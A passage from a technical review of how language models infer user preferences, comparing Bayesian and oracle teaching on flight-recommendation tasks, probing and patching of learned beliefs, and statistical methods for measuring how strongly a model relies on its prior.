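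AutoElicit had mixed results on the choice datasets. On Swissmetro, it was significantly more accurate without facts about the user than the willingness-to-pay prior was with them (69.3% compared with 62.5%). It was significantly worse on London trips, electric cars and beer, and the other three comparisons were inconclusive. Its probabilities were often poor. On electric cars, its log-loss was about 1.3, worse than the 0.69 it would have scored by giving each car a probability of 50%.

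Part of the reason may be that weights have no natural unit. AutoElicit also uses a fixed prior, rather than an elicited one, for how much people like an option apart from its features, such as driving compared with walking. This could matter on London trips, although AutoElicit did well on Swissmetro despite it.

The language model can also skip the prior and predict the choice directly from the user's description and past choices. *Agentic-Priors* found that this was never significantly better than updating an explicit prior. At cold start it was significantly worse on London trips and credit cards. As choices arrived, it fell further behind on Swissmetro, beer and both car surveys, by up to 17 points. The cause may be that language models don't reliably follow Bayes' rule when they update. Capstick and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-turbo's updates were similar to exact Bayesian ones for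 diabetes but clearly different for heart disease.

### Corrections by the user

A user can also tell the learner what it got wrong. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) tested this with 450 people who judged moral dilemmas and 449 who chose between films. A language model first identified ten qualities that might matter in each domain, such as humour or emotional depth in films. Each participant then made 20 choices. After every choice, two of the three groups saw three inferences from the program, such as "You love action intensity". One of these groups could confirm or remove each inference, and the other could change its strength on a five-point scale.

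The average of these responses, rescaled, becomes the centre θ̄ of a Gaussian prior. The program then looks for the weights θ that minimise

−log P(choices | θ) + (λ/2) × ‖θ‖² + (μ/2) × ‖θ − θ̄‖²

The second term pulls the weights towards zero and the third pulls them towards what the user said, with μ setting how strongly.

On dilemmas, confirming or removing inferences raised accuracy by 4.5 points compared with learning from the choices alone, and changing their strength raised it by 2.3 points. On films, changing the strength added 2.6 points, but confirming or removing inferences had no clear effect (−0.7). The corrections helped most when the program had only a few choices to learn from. These gains required a suitable μ, usually a small one. With the stronger prior used during the experiment, the gains fell to 1.8 and 1.1 points on dilemmas and to almost nothing on films.

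Double counting may be one reason a weak prior worked better. The program derives each inference from a choice the user has just made, so a user who confirms the inference adds little new evidence, yet the choice now influences both the likelihood and the prior. Corrections of this kind also can't help at cold start, because the program needs a choice before it has an inference to show.

The ten qualities contributed more than the corrections did. Restricting the reward function to them improved accuracy by 8.1 points on dilemmas and 6.8 on films compared with ten random combinations of features. But on films, a standard statistical method for reducing the number of features did about as well, so not all of the gain required a language model's knowledge of what people care about.

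Participants in every version of the experiment favored the preference summaries that used their corrections. This was true even of the film group that could only confirm or remove inferences, although its corrections had not made predictions more accurate. A user's approval of a summary is therefore weak evidence that it will predict their next choice.

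## Can training change how a model combines its prior with the choices?

New prompts hardly helped Gemma 2 9B in the flight task, but about an hour of further training doubled its accuracy. Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned three small models on recorded sessions of the task, ten for each of the 624 simulated users. Fine-tuning adjusts a model's parameters so that it is more likely to produce the recorded recommendations. The user's feedback is part of the input, but the model isn't trained to predict it, so what the model learns depends on the assistant that made the recommendations.

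### Oracle teaching and Bayesian teaching

In oracle teaching, the assistant in the recordings knows the user's preferences from the start and always recommends the flight the user will choose. In Bayesian teaching, the Bayesian Assistant makes the recommendations and knows only the user's earlier choices. It starts with a uniform prior, so its first recommendation is a guess. About 40% of its recommendations over the five rounds are wrong.

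The table shows how often each model matched the user's choice on new sets of flights, after one round and after five.

| Model | No further training | Oracle teaching | Bayesian teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% → 37% | 50% → 61% | 57% → 76% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36% → 38% | 48% → 62% | 57% → 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% → 37% | 43% → 53% | 55% → 68% |

After five rounds, models trained with Bayesian teaching were 13 to 15 percentage points more accurate than those trained with oracle teaching. They were within three points of the Bayesian Assistant's 58% accuracy after one round. After five, they trailed its 81% by five points (Gemma), six (Llama) and 13 (Qwen), so they still don't use all the information in the later choices.

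The training also improved what Gemma and Llama could report about the user. When a program chose flights using Gemma's stated beliefs, its accuracy was 48% before Bayesian teaching and 72% after. Gemma's own recommendations agreed with the program's 46% of the time before the training and 81% after. Llama's results were almost the same as Gemma's. With Qwen's stated beliefs, the program's accuracy barely changed, from 34% to 36%. Qwen had learned to recommend suitable flights without learning to describe what the user wanted, so asking it about the user would reveal little about how it chooses.

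A model can also learn to state accurate beliefs about preferences without fully using them in its recommendations. Qiu and colleagues trained Gemma only to state the reward function that the Bayesian Assistant considered most probable. A program that used Gemma's stated beliefs was then right 79% of the time, but Gemma's own recommendations were right only 55% of the time. Training on both the preferences and the recommendations brought the two figures to 79% and 78%. Correcting the original Gemma's clear failure to act on its beliefs therefore takes training on recommendations as well.

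### Why would best guesses teach better than right answers?

Van Steenkiste and Linzen explain that Bayesian teaching trains a model to imitate best guesses so that it learns to stay uncertain while it has little evidence. In theory, training on right answers can also produce this behavior. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) describes training on sequences that each come from a newly drawn artificial language, where the predictor with the lowest loss is the Bayesian one.

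Oracle teaching has the same structure, but with users instead of languages. Given unlimited training, an oracle-taught model would learn the correct probability of each flight, using the population distribution as its prior.

But the models were trained on only 31,200 recommendations. Suppose that a user's earlier choices give flight A a 60% chance of being the next choice, flight B 30% and flight C 10%. The oracle recommends A in only 60% of such cases, so a model has to average over many similar sessions to learn that A is the best guess. The Bayesian Assistant will usually recommend A in all of them, so each of its recommendations shows more clearly what the earlier choices imply.

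Qiu and colleagues tested a different explanation, that wrong answers help by keeping the model from memorising its training examples. They replaced 40% of the oracle's recommendations with a randomly chosen wrong flight, roughly matching the Bayesian Assistant's error rate. Gemma then reached only 45% accuracy after five rounds, so errors alone clearly don't explain the benefit. Unlike these random errors, the Bayesian Assistant's errors follow from the user's earlier choices.

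The result also fits the explanation in terms of noisy answers. A flight that the user would choose with probability p now appears as the answer with probability

0.6p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.4p

In the example, the three flights appear 44%, 32% and 24% of the time. A is still the most frequent answer, so a model with unlimited data would learn to recommend it, but A's lead over B has shrunk from 30 percentage points to 12. However, Qiu and colleagues found no significant improvement when they trained on more sessions. If the same holds for oracle teaching, noise in a limited sample cannot be the full explanation.

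### Three teachers with different priors

Bayesian teaching might also work because the teacher's uniform prior happens to be correct for the simulated users. To test this, Qiu and colleagues trained Gemma separately with each of three versions of the Bayesian Assistant that differed only in their priors. The first had the uniform prior. The second had the prior elicited from the original Gemma, under which users mostly had no preference except for fewer stops. The third had the opposite of Gemma's prior, so a leaning towards cheap flights, for example, would become one towards expensive flights.

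| Teacher's prior | Gemma after one round | Gemma after five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 57% | 76% |
| Gemma's own | 51% | 71% |
| Opposite of Gemma's own | 50% | 66% |

All three versions of Gemma saw the same sets of flights in training, so their results differ only because the teachers' priors led to different recommendations. The choice of prior changed Gemma's accuracy by up to ten points, but even the worst of the three teachers raised it by 29 points, to above the 61% that oracle teaching achieved. A correct prior is therefore only a small part of why Bayesian teaching works.

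The strict likelihood helps explain why a teacher with a poor prior is still useful. After the same choices, all three teachers have ruled out the same reward functions and differ only in the probabilities they assign to the rest. A model can therefore learn from any of them to rule out preferences that contradict the user's choices. The teacher's prior still had a lasting effect, since the gap between the first and third versions of Gemma was seven points after one round and ten after five.

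The five-point gap between the second and third versions may depend on the assumptions of the student, Gemma. Suppose the opposite prior is an exact mirror image, which swaps the probabilities of strong wishes for low and high values, and does the same for weak wishes. The two teachers are then equally accurate on average, because the simulated users also come in mirrored pairs. For every user who wants few stops, for example, there is one who wants many, and the teacher that does badly with the first does well with the second. If so, the gap cannot come from the quality of the teaching, and Gemma would have learned more from a teacher that shared its assumptions.

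The experiment provides weaker evidence about other users and other models. The test users were spread evenly over the 624 reward functions, which favours the teacher with the uniform prior. Among real travellers, who mostly want cheap and short flights, the order could be different. Qiu and colleagues trained only Gemma 2 9B in this way.

Accuracy also doesn't show how the students combined their priors with the choices. Gemma might have adopted the opposite teacher's prior and learned to update it well, or kept more of its own prior and learned to update it less well. Either could produce a score of 66%. Telling them apart would require measuring the trained model's prior and its response to evidence separately, and testing the model on populations with different preferences.

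### Users who make mistakes, and real people

The simulated users in training always picked the flight that best matched their preferences. Qiu and colleagues also tested Gemma on users who sometimes picked a different flight. When users did this between 10% and 60% of the time, the Bayesian-taught Gemma was more accurate than the original, the oracle-taught version and even the Bayesian Assistant that had taught it.

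Gemma can outperform the Bayesian Assistant it was trained to imitate because the Assistant's strict likelihood is wrong for users who sometimes make mistakes. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that a single random choice lowered the Assistant's accuracy from 81% to 68%, and that three lowered it to 42%. Gemma follows the strict rule only approximately, which may be why one odd choice misleads it less. A Bayesian learner with a softmax likelihood would be a fairer comparison.

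With the 500 human users, the Bayesian-taught models improved from round to round and consistently did better than the oracle-taught ones. They also did better than the original models in at least some of the three model families. The comparison is clearest when models are scored against people's stated preferences, which removes the effect of inconsistent choices. On that measure, the original Gemma scored highest at first, probably because of its prior, but the Bayesian-taught Gemma overtook it after seeing more choices.

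Bayesian teaching with a uniform prior therefore seems to make a model lose some of its useful knowledge of what people like. A teacher with a prior fitted to real travellers might prevent that loss, but none of the three teachers had such a prior.

### Does the skill carry over to other tasks?

Qiu and colleagues tested the trained models on two tasks that were not part of their training. In the first, users choose between hotels that differ in distance to downtown, price, rating and amenities. The second uses real products from a shopping site. A user might want a shirt that is machine washable, or one in size XL, and the model has to infer this from the products the user prefers. It is hard to list every possible preference in this task, so there is no Bayesian Assistant for it. Qiu and colleagues instead compared the trained models with models they had trained on the shopping task itself.

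The table gives the accuracy after five rounds.

| Task and model | No further training | Oracle teaching on flights | Bayesian teaching on flights | Training on shopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels, Gemma | 37% | 53% | 66% | – |
| Hotels, Llama | 41% | 56% | 65% | – |
| Hotels, Qwen | 36% | 48% | 59% | – |
| Shopping, Gemma | 54% | 61% | 73% | 84% |
| Shopping, Llama | 59% | 63% | 70% | 82% |
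| Shopping, Qwen | 43% | 66% | 69% | 81% |

The Bayesian-taught models scored about ten points lower on hotels than on flights, although only the features had changed and a Bayesian Assistant for hotels still reaches 81%. On shopping, they closed between half and two thirds of the gap to models trained on that task, except for Llama, which closed just under half. Bayesian teaching did better than oracle teaching in every case, but the difference for Qwen on shopping could be due to chance.

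Li, Chang and Garcia (2026), in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, found no such transfer. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to imitate a Bayesian agent on three tasks in which the model also had to choose what to ask: recommending films, working out hidden electronic circuits and guessing words. When they trained it on two of the tasks and tested it on the third, the training didn't improve its performance, and in one case made it worse.

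The flight, hotel and shopping tasks all involve comparing the option a user prefers with the rejected ones and applying the result to new options. The film, circuit and word tasks have little in common beyond the need to update beliefs. The flight sessions may therefore have taught the models a reusable way of comparing options, which is a narrower skill than following Bayes' rule in general.

### What the training changes inside the model

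Two models can make the same recommendation for different reasons, so Tsvilodub and colleagues compared the trained versions of Gemma with the Bayesian Assistant. They counted how often each model agreed with the assistant, whether or not the user did. The Bayesian-taught Gemma agreed 84% of the time and the oracle-taught one 69%. When the Bayesian-taught model disagreed, it gave the assistant's second choice an average probability of 52% and its last choice 17%. The oracle-taught model gave them 48% and 26%, so its disagreements followed the assistant's ranking less closely.

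Rearranging the earlier rounds made no significant difference to either model. Bayes' rule requires this, but *Everything Is Prediction* notes that language models' predictions often change with the order of the examples in the prompt.

Next, the researchers used linear probes to decode each model's beliefs from its activations after four rounds. These beliefs are the prior for the fifth recommendation. The KL divergence between the decoded beliefs and the assistant's was 0.25 for the Bayesian-taught model and 0.40 for the oracle-taught one. For a uniform guess, it was between 0.62 and 0.77, depending on the feature. Both models had therefore learned something about the user, and the Bayesian-taught one had learned more.

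A probe can find information that the model never uses. To check whether the beliefs affect the recommendation, Tsvilodub and colleagues replaced them, a technique called patching. For the belief that a user wants short flights, it works like this:

1. Take the 500 training examples in which the Bayesian Assistant was most convinced of this, and average the model's activations over them.
2. Run the model on a new session. From the user's feedback in the fourth round onwards, over about 33 tokens and eight layers of the network, mix the model's own activations half and half with that average.
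3. Let the model make its fifth recommendation.
4. Give the Bayesian Assistant the same belief, and check whether it and the model now recommend the same flight.

The new belief changes the assistant's recommendation in about a third of sessions, so a model that ignored it would still be right in the other two thirds. The researchers therefore used balanced accuracy, on which a model that never switches scores 0.5. It averages how often the model switches to the right flight when it should and how often it keeps its recommendation when it should.

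The Bayesian-taught Gemma scored 0.77 and the oracle-taught one 0.52 (0.54 in a breakdown by feature). Random activations of the same size had almost no effect, so the content of the patch mattered. When the Bayesian-taught model failed to follow a new belief, it usually kept its old recommendation. It switched in 88% of cases where the assistant's beliefs changed most, but in only 66% where they changed least.

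Tsvilodub and colleagues chose the layers and tokens that worked best for the Bayesian-taught model. This weakens the comparison, because the oracle-taught model might use its beliefs at different layers or tokens.

### As Bayesian as its beliefs allow

The oracle-taught model could be worse because its beliefs are worse or because it uses them poorly. To separate these possibilities, Tsvilodub and colleagues first swapped beliefs by patching averages from one model into the other. They then decoded each model's beliefs and had a program choose the flight with the highest expected reward, as the Bayesian Assistant does.

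| Measure | Bayesian-taught Gemma | Oracle-taught Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy with a belief from the same model | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| Balanced accuracy with a belief from the other model | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Agreement with the Bayesian Assistant, model's own recommendations | 84% | 69% |
| Agreement with the Bayesian Assistant, program using decoded beliefs | 86% | 78% |

Better beliefs helped the oracle-taught model but didn't raise it to 0.77, so it must also be worse at using them. The program's results support this. Using each model's own beliefs, the program beat the oracle-taught model by nine points but the Bayesian-taught model by only two.

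This is why Tsvilodub and colleagues say the Bayesian-taught model is as Bayesian as its beliefs allow. An exact calculation from its beliefs about the user would hardly improve its recommendations, and most of its remaining disagreement with the Bayesian Assistant comes from those beliefs. The researchers don't consider it a genuine Bayesian decision maker, however, because it followed the patched beliefs only part of the time.

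The phrase depends on the probes, which find only what a simple linear formula can read. If the model holds better beliefs in a more complicated form, it uses them less well than these figures suggest. The phrase also doesn't fit every model. For Llama, the program gained three points over the Bayesian-taught version and ten over the oracle-taught one, much as for Gemma. For Qwen, it gained seven points over the Bayesian-taught version and six over the oracle-taught one, and patching the Bayesian-taught version had almost no effect. Qwen was also the model whose stated beliefs had not improved, so its better recommendations may come from a different kind of computation.

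Even Gemma seems mostly to gather the evidence afresh for each recommendation, rather than use each round's posterior as the next round's prior. The two methods give the same answer in exact arithmetic. Tsvilodub and colleagues blocked some of the connections through which the model uses earlier text. When each recommendation could use only the feedback from the round just before it, agreement with the Bayesian Assistant fell from 84% to 56%. It fell only to 68% when the final recommendation could use all the earlier rounds at once but the rounds could not build on each other.

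### Teaching a model to write its beliefs down

A model can also learn to write out its beliefs before it acts. In the film task by Li, Chang and Garcia, a simulated user has hidden weights on eight film features. The model asks the user to compare ten pairs of films and then recommends one of 40 others. It succeeds if it recommends the user's favourite of the 40.

Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 3.2% of the time without training, and 8.5% after learning to imitate only the Bayesian agent's questions and recommendations. When it also learned to write down the estimated weights after each answer, and a score for every film before recommending one, it succeeded 34.5% of the time, compared with 41% for the Bayesian agent.

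The model without written beliefs asked fairly good questions. An exact calculation from the answers it received achieved much of the agent's success, whereas giving the model the agent's own questions hardly helped. As with the original Gemma, much of the difficulty was in turning the evidence into a recommendation. The agent's prior matched the simulated users, so the experiment doesn't show whether written beliefs would help a model overcome a wrong prior.

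A teacher that followed Bayes' rule more exactly produced a better student on films, but a worse one on circuits when the student imitated only the teacher's actions. On films, the more exact teacher raised the student's success from 34.5% to 40.9%. On circuits, both teachers solved every problem, but the approximate teacher's students solved 92% and the exact teacher's solved 64%. The exact teacher's student asked good questions but then made mistakes in its final answer. Li, Chang and Garcia suspect that the exact teacher chose among equally good questions less predictably, which made it harder to imitate.

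## How can sensitivity to the prior be measured and compared across models?

Suppose a model has seen a traveller pick three fast flights, each of which favours "time-minded" by 4 to 1, and it still gives "time-minded" a probability of only 2.8%. There are at least two ways to arrive at this answer. The model may have started at 1 to 99 and used a quarter of the evidence, or it may have started at about 1 to 2,240 and updated fully:

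- 64^(1/4) / 99 = 2.83 / 99, or odds of about 1 to 35
- 64 / 2,240, also about 1 to 35

The third answer alone cannot separate these explanations, but the answers before and after it can.

| Fast flights in a row | Starts at 1 to 99, uses a quarter of the evidence | Starts at 1 to 2,240, uses all of it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.04% |
| 1 | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 2.8% |
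| 4 | 3.9% | 10.3% |
| 5 | 5.4% | 31.4% |
| 6 | 7.5% | 64.6% |

The first model multiplies the odds by 1.4 with each choice and needs to update more on the evidence. The second multiplies them by 4 and needs a less extreme prior. The change per choice is often more reliable than the starting estimate for telling these problems apart, because models that answer in whole percentages would give starting estimates of 1% and 0%, a difference that could come from rounding.

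*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* reports the total change in log-odds in decibans (ten times the base-10 logarithm of the odds). After three fast flights, a Bayesian learner's log-odds change by 18.1 decibans, whatever its prior. The second model's log-odds above also change by 18.1 decibans, and the first model's change by 4.5.

### Prior weight and evidence weight

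Economists usually estimate the influence of the prior and of the evidence together. The method goes back to Grether (1980), in *Bayes rule as a descriptive model*, who tested psychologists' claim that people ignore prior information when they revise their beliefs. His experiments confirmed it for people who were inexperienced or had no money at stake, with less clear results for the others. The model behind the method is Bayes' rule with two extra numbers:

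log posterior odds = b × log prior odds + a × log likelihood ratio

Here b is the prior weight and a is the evidence weight. Both are 1 for an exact Bayesian learner. A prior weight below 1 means that the learner gives its prior too little influence, and an evidence weight below 1 means that it infers too little from the evidence. A researcher collects many answers and estimates both weights by linear regression.

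*Belief Bias Identification* (2024) estimated these weights for people who judged a probability of success from a series of trials. The prior weight was 0.68 and the evidence weight was 2.20, so on average these people gave too little weight to their priors and too much to the evidence. Someone with these weights who started at odds of 1 to 99 for "time-minded" would be 99.8% sure of it after three fast flights, while an exact Bayesian learner would be 39% sure.

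The regression needs answers from several different priors. If every session starts from the same prior, its effect is a constant, which the regression cannot separate from a general bias toward one of the answer words. One solution is to state a prior in the prompt and vary it. *Represented but misread* (2026) did this with models that judged whether texts came from AI. Base models, which have had no post-training (such as training to follow instructions), shifted their log-odds in the right direction, but by only 6% to 51% of the correct amount. If a text is equally typical of AI and non-AI writing and the prompt gives a 90% base rate for AI, such a model would put the probability of AI between 53% and 75%.

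Those figures are based on treating the probabilities of two answer words as the model's beliefs. *Represented but misread* calls this an idealisation, because the base models gave the two words only about half of their total probability. A low weight on a stated base rate also isn't necessarily a mistake if the base rate could change. Finally, a model may use a prior stated in the prompt differently from the assumptions it already has, which are the ones that matter for a new user.

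Using a model's own stated prior avoids that problem, but the stated prior is noisy, and the noise pulls the estimated prior weight towards zero. If the variance of the noise is a quarter of the variance of the true prior log-odds, an exact Bayesian learner appears to have a prior weight of 0.8 instead of 1. *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* (2024) corrected for this noise in priors that people reported after seeing a grid. It used the correct prior, which the researchers knew from the grid, as an instrument. The regression then used only the part of the reported priors that the grid could explain, which excludes random reporting errors. For a language model, the instrument could be a description of the user that shifts the model's expectations by a known amount.

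An instrument does not help if the model acts on a different prior from the one it states. Qiu and colleagues warn that this may be true of Gemma. If a model states odds of 1 to 99 but acts on odds of 1 to 2,240, the regression gives it a prior weight of about 1.7, even though it weights its actual prior correctly.

The flight task raises another difficulty because it has 624 candidate reward functions and a strict likelihood. The likelihood ratio of a choice under any two candidates is usually 0, 1 or infinite, so its logarithm is zero or infinite. Simulated users who follow the softmax rule would solve this. Researchers would also have to compare specific reward functions rather than groups such as "likes cheap flights" and "likes expensive flights", because the likelihood ratio between two groups depends on how probable each member is within its group, which is part of the prior.

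### The slope of accuracy on distance from the prior

Qiu and colleagues' slope requires only the model's average expected weights, a list of users with known preferences, and the model's accuracy for each user.

A model's slope is informative only when compared with that of an exact Bayesian learner with the same prior, because even exact Bayesian updating can produce a negative slope. The exact learner that starts at 99 to 1 has a very steep negative slope because, after five choices, it recognises almost every price-minded traveller but only a third of the time-minded ones.

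Scores near chance flatten the slope. Suppose a model follows its beliefs on a share s of the option sets and guesses on the rest. Its accuracy is then

1/3 + s × (accuracy when it follows its beliefs − 1/3)

and its slope shrinks by the same factor s. A model whose beliefs would produce a slope of −50 shows a slope of −10 if it uses them only a fifth of the time. A model that always guesses has a slope of zero and seems perfectly fair to unusual users. Training that merely taught a model to act on its beliefs would make the slope steeper, although the prior had not changed.

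Slopes from different models are also measured from different starting points. If the average weight on price is 0 in one model's prior and −0.5 in another's, a user who cares only about low prices is at distance 1 from the first and 0.5 from the second. The average also doesn't show the shape of the prior, so a user at distance zero may have preferences to which the prior assigns zero probability.

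A better scale would be the logarithm of 1 / P(θ*), where P(θ*) is the prior probability of the user's true reward function. It takes the whole prior into account and is an upper bound on the extra log-loss that the prior can cause an exact Bayesian learner. However, it depends even more on eliciting the prior accurately, because a small error in a tiny probability changes its logarithm greatly.

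### Reversing what the model expects

Researchers can test sensitivity to the prior without eliciting it by changing the labels so that the prior favors the opposite answer while the underlying task stays the same. Austin and colleagues did this by swapping the names of the best and worst options. In the flight task, one could reverse the price scale in the text, so that a flight with a scaled price of 0.1 appears as $910 instead of $190. A user who wants low values on this scale then seems to want expensive flights. The Bayesian Assistant performs equally well either way, because its uniform prior gives both directions the same probability.

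With two types, we can use the model's two answers to separate its prior from its updating. Let P be the prior's contribution to the log-odds and E the evidence's contribution. If the choices go against the model's expectations, its log-odds for the true type are E − P, and with reversed labels they are E + P. Half the sum of these log-odds is E, and half the difference (the second minus the first) is P.

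| Model | Log-odds, ordinary labels | Log-odds, reversed labels | Evidence (E) | Prior (P) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts at 1 to 99, uses a quarter of the evidence | −3.56 | 5.64 | 1.04 | 4.60 |
| Starts at 1 to 2,240, uses all of it | −3.56 | 11.87 | 4.16 | 7.71 |

The calculation assumes that the new labels exactly reverse the model's expectations and don't affect how it learns. It also requires precise probabilities, since the two models' answers with reversed labels are 99.6% and 99.9993%. Accuracy would not distinguish them, because both would name the same type.

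The choice of users matters too. Reversing the price scale leaves a model's average accuracy over all 624 simulated users unchanged, apart from random variation, because it only makes users who want cheap flights look like users who want expensive ones and vice versa. The test therefore has to compare each user's results under both sets of labels, or start with users whose tastes are typical.

Names can also affect more than a model's expectations. Random strings may be harder to keep track of than ordinary words, and a model may respond to the absurdity of a label. Austin and colleagues limited the effect of particular words by drawing new adjectives and random strings for every run and shuffling the order of the options.

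In a separate test, they also fixed the model's first choice, so that all models responded to the same history. They set this choice to the option with the attractive name, gave it a reward between −2 and 2, and recorded whether the model switched on its next choice. In an ordinary bandit problem, a model that explores less also sees less evidence, which makes it explore even less.

### How much could the model have learned?

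Two models may also differ because one received more informative choices. A choice between flights that differ only in price reveals more about price than one between flights that differ in everything. Qiu and colleagues measure this with the information gain

g = log P(θ* | c, O) − log P(θ*)

where θ* is the user's true reward function, O the set of flights and c the user's choice. It is the rise in the log-probability that a learner gives to the truth. Under the strict rule, a choice that rules out half of the learner's probability has a gain of ln 2, or 0.69, and one that rules out two thirds has a gain of 1.10.

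Small differences in gain add up over a session. Suppose one model is tested on sets with an average gain of 0.4 for the Bayesian Assistant, and another on sets with an average gain of 0.8. After five rounds, the assistant's probability for the true reward function would rise from 1/624 to 1.2% in the first case and 8.8% in the second. A fair comparison therefore requires testing both models on the same sets. Qiu and colleagues controlled the gain by drawing 5,000 random sets and picking those with the value they wanted.

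The gain is a good measure of option sets when the reference learner stays the same, but a poor score for comparing models with different priors. After three fast flights, the learner that started at 1 to 99 and the even-odds learner have changed their log-odds by the same amount, yet the first has gained 3.67 and the second only 0.68. The even-odds learner had less to gain because its probability could at most double. Despite its smaller gain, it gives the truth a probability of 98%, compared with 39% for the other learner.

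### Rescaling an explicit prior

Someone who builds an explicit Bayesian learner can change its prior directly. Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling*, raise either the prior or the likelihood to a power α, which strengthens that component if α is above 1 and weakens it if α is below 1. For two types, α equals the prior weight or the evidence weight, depending on which one is scaled. The regression estimates these powers from a learner's answers, while power-scaling sets them and measures the effect.

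The table shows each learner's probability for "time-minded" after three fast flights.

| Change | Learner that starts at 1 to 99 | Learner that starts at even odds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 98% |
| Prior to the power 1/2 | 87% | 98% |
| Prior to the power 2 | 0.6% | 98% |
| Likelihood to the power 1/2 | 7.5% | 89% |
| Likelihood to the power 2 | 98% | 99.98% |

Powers of 1/2 and 2 make the effect easy to see, but Kallioinen and colleagues use powers very close to 1, which lets them estimate the new posterior by reweighting samples from the old one, without fitting the model again. When they rescale the prior, each sample's weight is its prior density raised to the power α − 1. They measure how far the posterior's cumulative distribution moves, on a scale from 0 to 1, and divide by the change in log₂ α. They treat a result of 0.05 or more as a sign of sensitivity. For a standard normal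 posterior, 0.05 corresponds to a shift of roughly 0.3 standard deviations each time α doubles.

Sensitivity to both the prior and the likelihood usually indicates that the prior and the data conflict, as for the first learner in the table. Sensitivity to the prior with little sensitivity to the likelihood indicates that the data provide little information compared with the prior. If the posterior is sensitive only to the likelihood, the data influence it much more than the prior does.

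Sparse data of this kind are common in preference inference. If a traveller takes the cheaper of two otherwise identical flights five times out of five, those choices are consistent with any strong dislike of high prices. Under softmax, the likelihood keeps rising as the price weight grows, so only the prior limits how large the inferred weight can be. Kallioinen and colleagues simulated a similar situation with 1,000 datasets of 25 yes-or-no outcomes each. Sensitivity to the prior was high when the features separated the two outcomes perfectly or almost perfectly, even though the statistical model was correct.

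In another example, they predicted body fat from 13 measurements and gave every weight the same, seemingly harmless normal prior. Wrist size varies far less than waist size, so its weight has to be much larger to have any effect. Adjusting each prior to the spread of its measurement reduced the wrist weight's sensitivity to the prior from 0.12 to 0.00 and moved its estimate from −1.45 to −1.86. The same could happen with flights if one feature hardly varies among the options.

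Power-scaling leaves a uniform prior unchanged, as the last column of the table shows, so it cannot detect when a uniform prior is wrong. It also cannot move a prior's centre independently of its width, or give probability to a reward function that had none. Kallioinen and colleagues warn against adjusting a prior until the warnings disappear, because a prior that reflects real knowledge may appropriately influence the result.

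### How many choices is a prior worth?

Prior effective sample size expresses a prior's strength as a number of observations. Morita, Thall and Müller (2008), in *Determining the Effective Sample Size of a Parametric Prior*, start with the simple case of a Beta(a, b) prior on the probability of success, which counts as a + b observations because each new observation adds 1 to that sum. They consider an effective sample size of 1 reasonable for a dataset of ten observations, but a prior with an effective sample size of 20 would dominate the data.

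For other priors, the effective sample size is found by updating a very vague prior with the same mean on m observations. It is the value of m at which the logarithms of the resulting posterior and the original prior have the closest curvature at the mean.

For a single weight under softmax, with β = 1 and two options that differ by x units in that feature, this works out as

m = 1 / (σ² × x² × p × (1 − p))

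where σ is the prior's standard deviation and p is the probability of either choice at the average weight. With an average weight of 0, σ = 1 and x = 1, the prior is worth 1 / 0.25 = 4 choices. If the options differ by 2 units, the same prior is worth only one choice, because each choice reveals more. Morita and colleagues stress that the size belongs to a prior and a likelihood together, so comparisons between models need the same options.

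The prior's width matters even more. Making the prior 16 times narrower, which is about how far the ranges in *Agentic-Priors* had to be widened, would raise its weight from 4 choices to 1,024, which is more than any user of a booking service would ever make.

A single total can also hide large differences between features. Morita and colleagues analysed a prior for a trial of two cancer drugs. Overall, the prior was equivalent to data from 1.5 patients, but the parts for each drug alone were equivalent to 547 and 757 patients, and the part for their interaction to 0.01. This suited the trial, because doctors knew each drug well but had no data on the combination. A prior on travellers' preferences could similarly be strong for price and weak for departure times.

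The method needs a smooth prior, so it does not apply directly to two types or 624 separate candidates. The number of choices needed to reach even odds serves a similar purpose in those cases. The definition of effective sample size is also disputed. *Predictively Consistent Prior Effective Sample Sizes* (2019) argues that after N new observations, the expected effective sample size should be the prior's plus N. Of the definitions it compares, only its own meets this condition. The documentation for *ess*, a function in the RBesT software that calculates these sizes, warns that the approach of Morita and colleagues can give very optimistic values for mixtures with many components. That is a concern for priors like those in *AutoElicit*, which mix the answers to 100 wordings of a question.

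### Does the prior conflict with the choices?

A strong prior is harmless if it suits the user, so it helps to check whether the user's choices are surprising under it. In *Checking for Prior-Data Conflict*, Evans and Moshonov (2006) calculate how probable each possible result was before anyone saw the data, then add up the probabilities of all results no more probable than the one that occurred. A small total indicates a conflict between the prior and the data.

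In one example, the prior is Beta(5, 20), which would suit a traveller who picks the fast flight about 20% of the time. Nine fast flights out of ten give a total of 0.0001, while one out of ten gives 0.74. For the learner that starts at 1 to 99, three fast flights in a row had a probability of

0.99 × 0.2³ + 0.01 × 0.8³ = 0.013

No other result was less probable, so the total is 1.3%. The check therefore gives a warning after three choices, while the learner still rates the traveller as probably price-minded.

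A warning about one user does not prove that the prior is wrong. If 1% of travellers are time-minded, 1.3% of travellers will produce this result. If 5% produce it, about 8% must be time-minded, and the prior needs correcting. The check is therefore most useful when a service applies it to many users.

Evans and Moshonov assume that the model of how people choose is correct, and they advise testing that model first. Otherwise, a traveller who clicks on whatever comes first could look like evidence against the prior. A uniform prior on the probability of picking the fast flight can never conflict with a fixed number of choices, because it makes every count of fast flights equally probable. Conflict becomes possible if the service instead watches until the traveller first picks a fast flight. If that happens after 19 slow flights, the probability under the prior of seeing at least that many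 is 1/20, or 5%. A traveller who never picked a fast flight could not produce such a record, yet the uniform prior gives a lot of probability to travellers who almost never pick one.

### A protocol for comparing models

The following protocol combines these measures and is a proposal, not an established method. Its main idea is to give an exact Bayesian learner the prior elicited from each language model, then run the learner on the same users and options that the language model sees.

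1. Choose the users, option sets and choices in advance, and use them for every model. Include typical users and users with the opposite preferences. Record the information gain of each set for one reference learner.
2. Before the first choice, elicit each model's prior and ask for recommendations on new sets.
3. Run one exact Bayesian learner from the population distribution and another from the elicited prior.
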